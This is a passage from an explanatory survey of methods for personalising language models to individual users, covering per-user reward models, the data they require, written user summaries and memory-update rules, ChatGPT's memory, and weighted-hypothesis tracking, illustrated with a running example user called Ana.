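On PRISM the figures are higher but the evidence is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey profiles, and collected 50 simulated choices for each pair of responses. PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a new simulated user, and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the instructions participants had written for their ideal assistant won only 61.9% of the time. This gap may overstate the benefit of learning from choices instead of from what people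 say they want, because a language model also judged the winners. PReF had therefore trained on choices from the same kind of judge that later scored it, an advantage the participants' instructions did not have.

### Learned vectors and prototypes

Other methods also rely on earlier users but store a different kind of information about each new one. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the fitting step with an encoder, a neural network that turns the pairs a user has labelled into a vector, a short list of numbers. The reward model uses this vector as an extra input. During training, the system encodes some of an earlier user's labelled pairs and adjusts the encoder and reward model so that the vector helps predict that user's other choices. The method, called VPL, needs several labels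 from each earlier user, but the users can have labelled different pairs.

The encoder produces a range of plausible vectors, which gives VPL a measure of uncertainty that it can use to choose questions. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed. For language, Poddar and colleagues built two kinds of artificial user from an existing dataset. One always chose the more helpful of two responses and the other the more honest, and the test covered only pairs on which they disagreed. A VPL model based on Llama 2 predicted 76% of the choices, while a pooled reward model predicted 47%. With the smaller GPT-2, VPL's accuracy was 75% for two kinds of user and 61% for four, and real populations presumably contain many more.

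*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for pluralistic alignment, represents both responses and users' tastes as points in an abstract space. In one version, each user has an ideal point, and the closer a response is to it, the more the user should like that response. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If one prototype stands for terse answers and another for expansive ones, the system might place Ana at 80% terse and 20% expansive. If she wanted answers even shorter than the terse prototype, no mixture could represent her preference, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In another version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so a single prototype could be terse about spreadsheets and expansive about history.

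Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR, a collection of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts, in which the labels depended only on length. Most users always preferred the longer summary, and the rest always preferred the shorter. With ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, against about 55% for an earlier personalised method. On real choices between generated images, PAL beat the best existing model even with a single prototype, and so without any personalisation. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to strict instructions to the raters, which made their choices reflect the instructions rather than their own tastes.

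Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on the Attributes users. After 20 answers, PReF scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. After five, VPL and PReF were about level, at 78% and 77%. It is not clear what these percentages measure. According to the table's caption, they are win rates against an unpersonalised model's responses, but according to the text they are AUC, a measure of how reliably a reward function separates preferred responses from rejected ones. The methods rank in the same order either way, but the figures can't be compared with those from other papers.

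### Where a model for each user does well

With plenty of data from each user, training a separate reward model for each one is hard to beat. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, each with 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons from only five to eight users. Separate reward models came second on all three. The best method, which trains one model on everybody's choices along with a learned vector for each user, improved on them by at most 6%. VPL did worse than both on the two datasets with simulated users.

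The benefit of personalisation depended mostly on how much the users disagreed. In one dataset, six simulated users had deliberately opposed tastes, and the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. The five human annotators in Reddit TL;DR agreed much more often. Following the majority would have predicted each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and nearly all the methods performed about equally.

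One simulated user in the remaining dataset agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences well, the winning method captured them only partly, and a pooled model failed to capture them. Sharing information across users reduces the data needed from each one, but it relies on users being similar, so it is riskiest for people with the most unusual tastes.

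The methods ranked differently for new users, each of whom Dong and colleagues gave between 30 and 300 labelled pairs. The most successful method, GPO (group preference optimisation), uses a network that takes the labelled pairs as input, much as VPL does. It came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the pooled model. But Ana would need half an hour to label 30 pairs and five hours to label 300.

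Dong and colleagues also found that personalising a reward model can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, which accuracy figures don't show. They call this the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already scored well in both areas, trained it further on one user's choices, and ran it on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users' choices. It hardly changed after training on the Reddit annotators' choices, but those annotators had also gained little from personalisation.

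A model trained on hundreds of Ana's choices about tone might start to score a crisp but wrong formula above a correct one. PReF's fixed features limit how far one user's choices can reshape the reward function, but large weights on style could still outweigh a feature that tracks accuracy. Dong and colleagues measured the tax on separate models, so its size for PReF is unknown. A designer can guard against the tax by combining the personal reward with a general one that no user's choices can alter.

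### Small gains on real choices

Most of the large gains so far came from simulated users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the actual choices of 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit TL;DR annotators. It also introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). Like PReF, MRM gives each user weights on shared base functions, but it uses only two because adding more made no noticeable difference.

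MRM uses meta-learning, which means training a system to adapt quickly. It learns better starting weights for new users than PReF, which starts them at zero. In each round of training, MRM takes an earlier user, adjusts the starting weights using a tenth of that user's choices, and checks how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the next adjustment will work better. If most people liked brevity, the starting weights for Ana's two features might be (0.5, 0). The predicted chance of her first choice would then be 0.62 before she answered anything, as high as PReF reached after one answer.

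The training also gives extra weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict after the adjustment. This raised accuracy only slightly for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of that shortfall must be chance, because with only a few test conversations per participant, some people will look unpredictable by bad luck. Removing the learned starting point had a larger effect, lowering overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

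The comparison included another method closely related to PReF, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same weighted sum of base functions but with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. New PRISM users supplied about three conversations each, and new Reddit users supplied 50 labelled pairs.

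| Method | What it stores for each user | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | Nothing | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | Vector computed from labelled pairs | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Weights on base functions | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | Weights adjusted from a learned start | 64.9% | 69.0% |

On PRISM, only MRM beat the pooled model, by 0.7 points. Cai and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for a version of MRM built on a newer reward model, but the table shows the version built on the same reward model as most of the other methods, for a fairer comparison. PAL's results on two versions of the same Reddit data depended heavily on the labels. It scored 91.6% when the labels came from simulated users who differed in a single, perfectly consistent way, and 65.9% when they came from real people.

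These results suggest that a designer should always test a personal reward function against a pooled one trained on the same data, because the personal part may contribute very little to a high score. They do not prove that real users have little individual taste, since PRISM's short responses and few conversations per person give a reward function little to learn from.

### What earlier users have to supply

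To learn PReF's shared features, several of the earlier users must have rated the same pairs of responses. If two people choose differently between the same two texts, the difference must come from the people or from noise. If everyone rates different texts, each column of the table holds a single entry, and the SVD has no pattern to find. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the learning problem as ill-posed without such overlap, and most existing datasets lack it. PRISM lacks it too, because the participants wrote their own prompts, so GPT-4o had to supply the choices.

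Ordinary use of a chatbot won't fill the gap, since two users hardly ever see the same pair of responses. An organisation would have to recruit people to rate a fixed set of pairs on topics they may not care about. At a minute each, the roughly 110,000 choices in the simulated PRISM data would have taken people about 1,800 hours, slightly more than the original PRISM study took in total. The smaller Attributes table would have taken 140 hours.

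LoRe shows that learning a weighted sum of base functions does not strictly require users to judge the same pairs. It trains the model to predict each user's choices on whichever pairs that user saw, and relies on the network that reads the text to connect the different pairs. A company could therefore train it on choices from normal use. On PRISM's real choices, however, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model, possibly because users' pairs did not overlap or because each person made few choices.

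Overlap is not enough if the earlier users are too much alike. Suppose every earlier user's weights for brevity and formality were a multiple of (1, −0.5), so that anyone who liked brevity also liked informality half as much. Their choices would depend only on brevity minus half of formality. No amount of such data could teach the system to score the two separately, so it could not represent Ana's preferences if she wanted short but formal emails to a regulator.

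Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out when the users are diverse enough. Kang measures success by regret, the total reward lost by recommending responses other than the user's best one. Kang proves that if the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which response is best, the regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they don't, the regret of any learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The users are diverse enough if every combination of features affects at least one user's score, though they can be diverse enough without this. The example above doesn't meet this stricter condition, because making a text half a point briefer and a full point more formal changes nobody's score.

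The theorem assumes a fixed set of users and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best, so it strictly covers only the earlier users, not a newcomer such as Ana. It does not require two people to rate the same pair, but it assumes that who is asking is independent of what they ask about, which is not true in PRISM. If only people who prefer long answers ask about history, the system cannot tell whether the preference for length comes from the person or the subject. Regret levelled off in Kang's experiments, but these were simulations in which the diversity condition held, so they do not show what happens when it fails.

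A clinic or a school could not work out from this how many people it would need, though the theory behind PAL comes closer to an answer. Chen and colleagues proved that the number of answers a new user must give grows with the number of prototypes and not with the length of the embedding, which explains how ten or twenty can be enough. But their bound on the error also contains a term for the earlier users, which becomes small only when the number of those users is well above the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that means more than a million people. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments needed far fewer people, but it shows that asking less of each new user means relying more on data from earlier ones.

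Simulated people are the obvious substitute. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, generated over a million synthetic preferences and trained a language model to adapt to a user from a few labelled choices in its prompt. To keep the data consistent, they added detail to any simulated person's description that was too vague to settle a choice, until it did. They also had a model list several viewpoints on each question before writing the answers, to make the data varied. In a study with real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to an unpersonalised model's 70% of the time. PReF's 67% with the volunteers also came from features learned entirely from simulated users, so synthetic data can evidently capture some of real people's tastes.

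The method can only capture the tastes that someone thought to simulate. The simulated users in Attributes differed in how long, formal, humorous, polite, enthusiastic, confident and engaging they liked responses to be. None of these attributes covers whether a person wants the reasoning behind a formula, as Ana may once she starts to teach. She could increase her weight on length, but a longer answer might just contain more pleasantries.

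## Writing and updating a summary of the user

A written summary can record a preference that no designer planned for, such as "wants the reasoning behind a formula". Any capable language model can act on that phrase without features learned from earlier users. The hard part is writing an accurate summary and keeping it accurate as the user's life changes.

### From conversations to a paragraph

The basic procedure needs no training.

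1. Select the history to summarise, which may be all of Ana's conversations, the latest ones or a sample.
2. Give it to a language model, with an instruction to describe what she wants from the assistant.
3. Store the resulting text.
4. Insert the text into the prompt whenever she asks something.
5. Rewrite the text at intervals as conversations accumulate.

Much depends on the instruction in step 2. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, show a model a few of a user's past prompts, each with a response the user chose and one the user rejected. They ask for a summary of under 100 words and tell the model to ignore the topics of particular conversations. After eight months of Ana's chats, a good summary might read:

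> The user wants formulas and work emails without explanation, and has asked for this many times. For history, they like long answers with digressions. As of March, they were an analyst at an insurer.

A bad one might read:

> Ana is a busy professional who dislikes detail. She is interested in the Thirty Years' War.

The bad summary records "terse at work" as "dislikes detail", so she will get too little detail in the evenings. It also includes a guess ("busy") and a topic she will mention herself whenever it matters. The good summary is only slightly longer, but it records when each preference applies, roughly how much evidence there is, and a date for the fact most likely to go out of date.

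Untrained models make this kind of mistake. In one of Nam and colleagues' tests, each simulated user simply preferred reading about either cats or dogs. An untrained model wrote that one of these users liked short, factual information and tended to reject detailed anecdotes. It had picked up a coincidental pattern in the three examples it saw and missed the user's preference for one animal.

### Rebuild, amend or keep notes

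Step 5 can follow one of three rules. One is to rebuild, which means discarding the old summary and summarising the whole history again. Each version then depends only on the conversations, so a mistake in one version cannot affect the next, but each rebuild takes more compute than the last because the history has grown.

A system can amend a summary by giving the model the old version and the new conversations and asking for a revision. The *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) proposes this for services with very many users. The model processes the full log once, then updates the summary regularly, for example weekly. The report's summaries are a few hundred tokens long, 92% shorter than the histories they summarise.

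The third rule is to write short dated notes ("3 March: wanted only the formula"), never edit them, and summarise the relevant ones when Ana asks a question. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory built on such a record, in which new facts never overwrite old ones and each fact links to the messages it came from.

*MemWeaver* (2025) combines elements of these rules. It summarises each new batch of behaviour separately, keeps all the batch summaries, and writes a new overall profile from them each time, without rereading the full history or using the old profile.

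The table shows how much text the model must read under each rule over 50 updates. It assumes 5,000 tokens of new conversation per update, a 500-token profile and 200-token batch summaries.

| Rule | Tokens read over 50 updates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from the whole history | 6.4 million | Cost grows with the history |
| Amend the previous summary | 275,000 | Mistakes carry over |
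| Summarise each batch, then combine | 505,000 | Details lost from a batch summary stay lost |
| Keep dated notes | 250,000, plus the notes read for each response | Search may return outdated notes |

### How amending goes wrong

Suppose each amendment has a 2% chance of dropping or distorting the sentence about Ana's taste in history. After 50 amendments, the sentence has a 36% chance of being intact (0.98 to the 50th power). A rebuilt summary carries the 2% risk only once, however old the history is, and the next rebuild can correct any error.

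This calculation treats errors as independent, but a model that has read "dislikes detail" may take Ana's next short message as confirmation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both problems in AI agents that write down lessons from tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in a single pass, but only ten by the tenth round when it revised them after every puzzle.

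In another test on the same kind of puzzle, Zhang and colleagues varied what the model could see and do at each update. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite earlier lessons and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. It rose to 70.0% when the model also could not see the earlier lessons while writing, and to 76.6% when the system kept the raw records and wrote no lessons. They call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, while forbidding rewrites raised it by about 7. This suggests that old mistakes leading to new ones did at least as much harm as rewriting. Writing lessons at all, instead of keeping the raw records, accounts for the last 6.6 points. One wrong rule is enough to fail a puzzle, whereas a slightly wrong profile can still be useful, so the damage to user summaries may well be smaller.

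The same experiments help explain how a summary loses the words "at work". When a model merges lessons from different kinds of task, it tends to drop the conditions under which each lesson applies. The model preserved lessons better when it summarised each kind of task separately. Ana's summary would then have separate paragraphs for work and history, each updated only from conversations on that subject.

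Amending also gives recent remarks too much influence, because at each update the model reads thousands of tokens of new conversation but only one sentence summarising months of earlier evidence. If Ana is tired one evening and asks for the short version of the Peace of Westphalia, the amended summary can easily say "now prefers brief answers on history". Even a correct change can destroy information. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of a memory that replaced "accountant" with "data scientist" when the user changed profession. When later asked about the earlier profession, the system answered that it was unspecified. When Ana plans a lesson on probability, she might reasonably expect an assistant to remember that she knows insurance mathematics.

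A designer can tell the model to be more conservative about removing entries, but it can then keep outdated ones. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests an update prompt that forbids removing an entry unless a new message directly contradicts it, and notes that deployed systems also tend to be conservative. Under that rule, "wants no explanation at work" would stay in the summary after Ana left her job at the insurer, because starting to teach doesn't directly contradict it.

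In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. Their scenarios include an assistant that tracks someone's budget, diet and schedule. One system rewrites its whole memory to stay within a size limit. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna doing the rewriting, it gave outdated answers about only 4% of the attributes that had changed, but 97% of the tested facts were missing from its memory by the end. A system that stored and searched the raw conversations lost nothing, but it gave outdated answers 54% of the time, often because the search did not return the current version.

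The trade-off is avoidable. SimpleMem, which has the model extract short items and then retrieves them as needed, lost none of the facts with the same model and gave outdated answers 9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found that providers risk losing facts whenever they upgrade the model that maintains the memory. When the researchers switched that model at session 30, the share of facts surviving in one self-rewriting system fell by an extra 64 percentage points, but the switch barely affected systems that retrieve stored passages or items.

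Notes seem to be the most durable of the three, at least for facts. *Reglos* tested its system on 296 questions about the first quarter of 40 users' histories. The system answered 64.5% correctly when it had seen only that quarter and 66.9% when it had seen everything, so later conversations did not reduce its accuracy on earlier ones. It had the most trouble with preferences that belonged to someone other than the user. If Ana mentions that her sister can't stand long emails, the system may record the dislike as Ana's, and keeping all its notes will not correct that error.

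For a summary that has to stay short, amending often and rebuilding occasionally is a reasonable compromise. Rebuilding at every tenth update would take about a million tokens in the example above, less than a sixth of the tokens needed to rebuild every time, and no error could pass through more than nine amendments. The system would have to keep the original conversations, which carries the same privacy risks as a log.

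### Rewarding summaries that predict

Better update rules cannot help if the model cannot select what belongs in a summary. Developers cannot simply train it on correct examples, because there are no reference summaries of a user to train on. Instead, they can judge a summary by whether another model can use it to predict what the user does.

An early version of this idea came from Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, short for reinforcement learning from prediction feedback. They worked with records of films people had rated, books they had reviewed and places they had visited. The summariser, a small Gemini model, reads 50 of a person's past activities and writes a summary. A larger Gemini model, which stays fixed, reads only the summary and guesses the person's next activity from four options. The summariser's reward is

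reward = (1 if the guess is right, otherwise 0) + w × (length reward)

where the length reward is higher for shorter summaries, up to a cap, and w sets how much brevity counts. A penalty also keeps the summariser from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

Training improved the predictions made from the model's summaries by 13.4%. The trained summaries also did 12.4% better than the full list of activities while being 74% shorter, so leaving out noise helped. Wu and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, in which a language model graded each summary for coherence, accuracy and coverage. Summaries trained on prediction did 22% better at the prediction task than summaries trained on these grades, which suggests that a summary can read well and still leave out what matters. The training carried over to 16 of 19 other tasks and datasets, such as naming a person's favourite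 film genre. But a summary that helps predict which book Ana will buy next may not help predict how she wants a formula explained.

PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), by Nam and colleagues, brings the idea closer to that problem by predicting choices between responses. It trains a summariser together with a reward model that takes the summary as input. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward model's scores for two responses into the probability of the user's actual choice, and the summariser's reward is the logarithm of that probability. Suppose Ana has picked the longer of two answers about history. Given the summary "dislikes detail", the reward model might assign her choice a probability of 20%, for a reward of −1.61. Given "likes long answers about history", it might assign 80%, for a reward of −0.22. Over many such cases, the summariser learns to keep conditions such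 as "about history", which the first summary left out. Training alternates between the two models, so the reward model also learns to use the summaries.

Nam and colleagues' main artificial test used simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. PLUS predicted 69% of their choices, compared with 58% for a pooled reward model and 60% for a reward model trained on summaries from an untrained summariser. A reward model given each user's true preference also scored 69%, so the summaries were as useful as the true preference. Summaries by GPT-4o did no better than the untrained summariser's, even with a larger reward model trained to read them. VPL, which stores each user as a vector, scored 58%, well below its result in Poddar and colleagues' test with two similar kinds of user.

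PRISM's real users were much harder to predict. For people whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices and the pooled model 59.8%. For 308 people who were not in the training data, PLUS predicted 59.7% and the pooled model 62.9%. With about a thousand test comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so neither gap is conclusive. But the results show no sign that the summaries helped to predict the choices of new users, for whom a deployed system needs them most.

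Nam and colleagues emphasise another result more. They gave GPT-4o the summaries of the 308 new users, and a reward model scored the personalised responses above GPT-4o's ordinary ones 72% of the time. The reward model was given each person's survey answers, but it predicted new users' actual choices only 62.3% of the time. Many of the published summaries would also suit almost anyone. One describes a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity", and others mention detailed, factual or balanced answers. A fairer test would have compared the personalised responses with ones GPT-4o wrote using another user's summary. GPT-4.1 predicted which of two responses a new user had chosen with 74.35% accuracy, both with and without the summary.

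With a trained summariser, much of the work happens before the user arrives. Wu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 960,000 summaries per dataset, and the larger model made a prediction from each summary. Nam and colleagues used two to four high-end H200 GPUs and, for PRISM, 20,000 training examples from 1,000 people. After training, a new user requires no more computation than with an untrained summariser, and possibly less, because the trained one has only 3 billion parameters. New users also don't have to compare responses. In the artificial test, accuracy was 68.3% when the summariser saw only ordinary conversations, about one percentage point lower than with labelled choices.

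### Checking a persona against the user's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) also uses prediction to test what a model writes about a user, but does so separately for each user and without changing the model's weights. The method typically works from 5 to 15 pairwise comparisons and sets some of them aside for checking.

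1. A language model looks at one of Ana's comparisons, guesses which response she chose and explains why. The system discards the explanation if the guess was wrong.
2. The system repeats this ten times with different subsets of her comparisons. It keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the choices it set aside.
3. The model turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of Ana.
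4. With the persona in the prompt, the system runs another ten trials to find which of her past comparisons are the most useful examples.
5. The persona and examples go into the prompt of an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two new responses she would prefer.

The check in step 2 helps show why Ana chose as she did, since only the right explanation should help predict her other choices. With ten comparisons, the process might take about 200 short model calls, which is much less compute than training a model but much more than writing one summary.

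Ryan and colleagues compared the method with VPL and PAL. Their experiment is one of the few to test written descriptions against learned vectors and prototypes. They used conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons and only pairs on which several LLM judges disagreed, so the scores are lower than in most other tests. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

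| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| LLM judge with a running list of notes | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe scored higher than VPL and PAL, but with only 89 test users the margins of error are four to six points and the ranges overlap. On PRISM, with 378 test users, VPL beat SynthesizeMe by three points, a gap that chance would not easily explain. But with a smaller Llama model on Chatbot Arena, PAL reached 60.6% and SynthesizeMe 54.8%. Neither design has a clear lead. However, SynthesizeMe improves when a stronger model reads its prompts, and it needs no training on earlier users beyond a one-off tuning of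 the instruction for writing personas.

The pooled reward model beat all of them by at least six points, and adding SynthesizeMe to it changed little. The pooled model had more training data, because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full datasets before filtering. But Cai and colleagues' results for personal reward functions on PRISM are consistent with this result. An organisation with thousands of comparisons from its own users should probably train on those first.

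It is also doubtful how much the persona contributes to SynthesizeMe's success. With the largest Llama on Chatbot Arena, past comparisons alone gave 62.0% accuracy, and adding the persona did not change this. The persona alone gave 53.7%, below the 56.7% of a judge given no information about the user. Personas did help the 8-billion-parameter model. Ryan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check whether the personas fitted what PRISM participants had said they wanted. It rated 56% of the largest Llama's personas a strong match, but also 46–47% of personas taken from a random other user. Like the summaries from PLUS, many of these descriptions are close to generic. A designer who stores a summary of Ana would do well to store a few of her actual choices too.

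### ChatGPT's memory since June 2026

ChatGPT, the largest deployed system, has moved from notes to a written profile. Its first memory, in April 2024, was a list of saved facts, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that introduced the current version. The model wrote to the list only during a conversation and usually only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Entries went out of date, and Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they could also contradict one another. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that drew on past chats to supplement the list.

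The 2026 version bases the whole memory on this process. Between conversations, it combines information from many chats, including things the user mentioned only in passing, into a profile. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as connected prose that users can read and correct, with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI does not disclose whether each pass rebuilds the profile or amends it.

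Dreaming also revises the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, the profile has an entry about a planned July visit to Singapore, and the system rewrites the entry in the past tense once the trip is over. A system that updates only when the user says something new would miss this change. If Ana tells the assistant in June that she starts teaching in September, the profile should change in September even if she doesn't mention it again.

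OpenAI tested ChatGPT on three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following preferences, and accounting for the passage of time. The Decoder reports that the success rate for recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The rate for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the rate for accounting for the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These gains are large, but they come from the company's own tests. They also compare whole generations of the product, so they cannot show how much the written profile contributed.

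OpenAI says it could offer Free users a version of dreaming good enough to release only after cutting the compute needed to serve them by a factor of about five. It gives no absolute figure. A background process has to run before anyone knows whether the user will come back, so it uses the most compute per answer for people who rarely use the assistant.

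## Maintaining several weighted hypotheses about the user

A summary profile gives one account of the user, so the model that writes it has to decide what each piece of evidence means as it arrives, though the evidence is often ambiguous. If Ana picks the shorter of two email drafts, she may want short answers to all work questions, she may have been in a hurry, or she may have disliked the phrase that opened the longer draft. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues) points out that preference data record which response a user chose but not why. The paper uses a language model to infer what sort of person might prefer each response, including the rejected one.

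If a summary commits to the wrong explanation of a user's choices, the right one is lost until the model happens to infer it again. A system that stores several explanations can wait to decide between them, using later choices as evidence for or against each one. This takes more computation, because the system has to test every explanation against every new choice.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) measured the risk of keeping only one explanation. In its tasks, a language model works out a hidden rule from labelled examples, writes it as text and keeps revising it. One poor revision can overwrite a good rule, and on one task, accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across separate runs. On another, the model had to discover that the label depended on whether four numbers had an even sum. The best of five separate runs was always right, but a simple vote among the five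 was right only 67% of the time because wrong rules outvoted the correct one. A set of ten rules, weighted by how well each predicted the examples, scored 100%. Storing several hypotheses without weights is therefore not enough. However, these were small artificial tasks in which one rule was exactly right, whereas no single rule is likely to explain all of Ana's choices.

### Hypotheses from writing samples

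*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025), an early system for describing users through hypotheses, starts from a few texts that the user has written. A language model proposes hypotheses about the user's style, personality and opinions. A search procedure tests them against those texts and refines them, concentrating on the most accurate ones while still trying others. The system keeps at most ten hypotheses, without weighting them, and puts them in the prompt whenever a model writes for that user.

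The main test used seven sample texts from each of twenty writers, ten of emails and blog posts and ten of news. The competing method, DITTO, fine-tunes a separate copy of the Mistral 7B model for each writer, training it to prefer the writer's texts to its own. A Gemini model judged which system's new texts suited the writer better. HyPerAlign, using GPT-4 prompted with the hypotheses, won 97% of comparisons on emails and blog posts and 55% on news. Some of that lead must come from GPT-4 being a stronger model than Mistral 7B. When HyPerAlign also used a Mistral 7B model, it won 67% on both kinds of text, even though it involves no training.

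However, the judge used the same hypotheses as its marking criteria, so a text could win by following a mistaken description of the author. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge the problem and suggest showing the judge the author's own texts instead. One of their examples shows that a hypothesis can be too specific. A user had ended an invitation to an ice-cream social with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!", and the system stored the line as an example of the user's humour. When asked for a Thanksgiving invitation, the model copied the joke word for word.

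In another task, the system learned hypotheses about when a request is safe to answer. Its training prompts included harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill the lights". On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the hypotheses reduced the average harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 0.57 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Gârbacea and Tan also describe the models as more helpful, but StrongReject doesn't measure helpfulness, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The results are evidence that written hypotheses can steer a model, but they provide little evidence about personalisation because the task involved no individual users.

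HyPerAlign's hypotheses can be true together, since a person can use both slang and exclamation marks. A list of them describes style well. To find out why Ana prefers some answers to others, a system needs explanations that make different predictions and a way to compare them as she makes more choices.

### How HyperTrace updates its hypotheses

HyperTrace, Shen and colleagues' system, builds on a method for working out what characters in a story believe. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had a language model maintain four guesses about a character's thoughts and weight each by how likely it made the character's next action. On one set of questions about characters' beliefs, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 76%. Both systems imitate sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that track something hidden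 using a set of weighted guesses.

In HyperTrace, the guesses are sentences about what the user wants, and the actions are the user's choices between responses. HyperTrace doesn't train a model, so a developer can use it with a commercial model whose weights are unavailable. It handles each exchange as follows.

1. **Skip uninformative exchanges.** A language model judges five times whether the exchange contains evidence of a preference. If most of the verdicts are negative, as they might be for a greeting or a typing error, the hypotheses stay as they are.
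2. **Propose five hypotheses.** At the first informative exchange of a conversation, the system retrieves the five stored hypotheses closest to the user's message. The model decides for each of five slots whether to reuse one of these or write a new hypothesis. At later exchanges, it revises or replaces each hypothesis in the light of the new choice.
3. **Score the responses.** For each hypothesis, the model scores every candidate response by how well it would suit a user who fitted that hypothesis.
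4. **Convert scores to probabilities.** The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into the probability of the choice the user actually made. With more than two responses, the probability of choosing one is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all of them.
5. **Multiply.** The system multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by that probability, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
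6. **Resample.** If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the system draws a new set of five from the old one at random, in proportion to the weights. Weak hypotheses tend to disappear, and strong ones appear more than once.
7. **Merge duplicates and add new axes.** The system merges hypotheses that say nearly the same thing. The model then fills the free slots with hypotheses about other aspects, or axes, of preference, such as tone if the remaining ones are all about length.
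8. **Store.** When the conversation ends or its subject changes, the system adds the hypotheses to long-term memory with topic labels.

The language model supplies the hypotheses and scores, and ordinary code does the arithmetic in steps 4 and 5. Language models can be poor at that arithmetic. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could use a simulated user's earlier choices to recommend one of three flights. Without special training, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did about as well as guessing at matching the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule.

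In a simpler test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often became too certain. Today's best models are much stronger and may do better, but a few lines of code can multiply five pairs of numbers without error.

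### Ana's case with three hypotheses

Suppose the three earlier hypotheses each start with a weight of 1/3: Ana wants short answers to work questions, to anything she asks during office hours, or only to requests for formulas.

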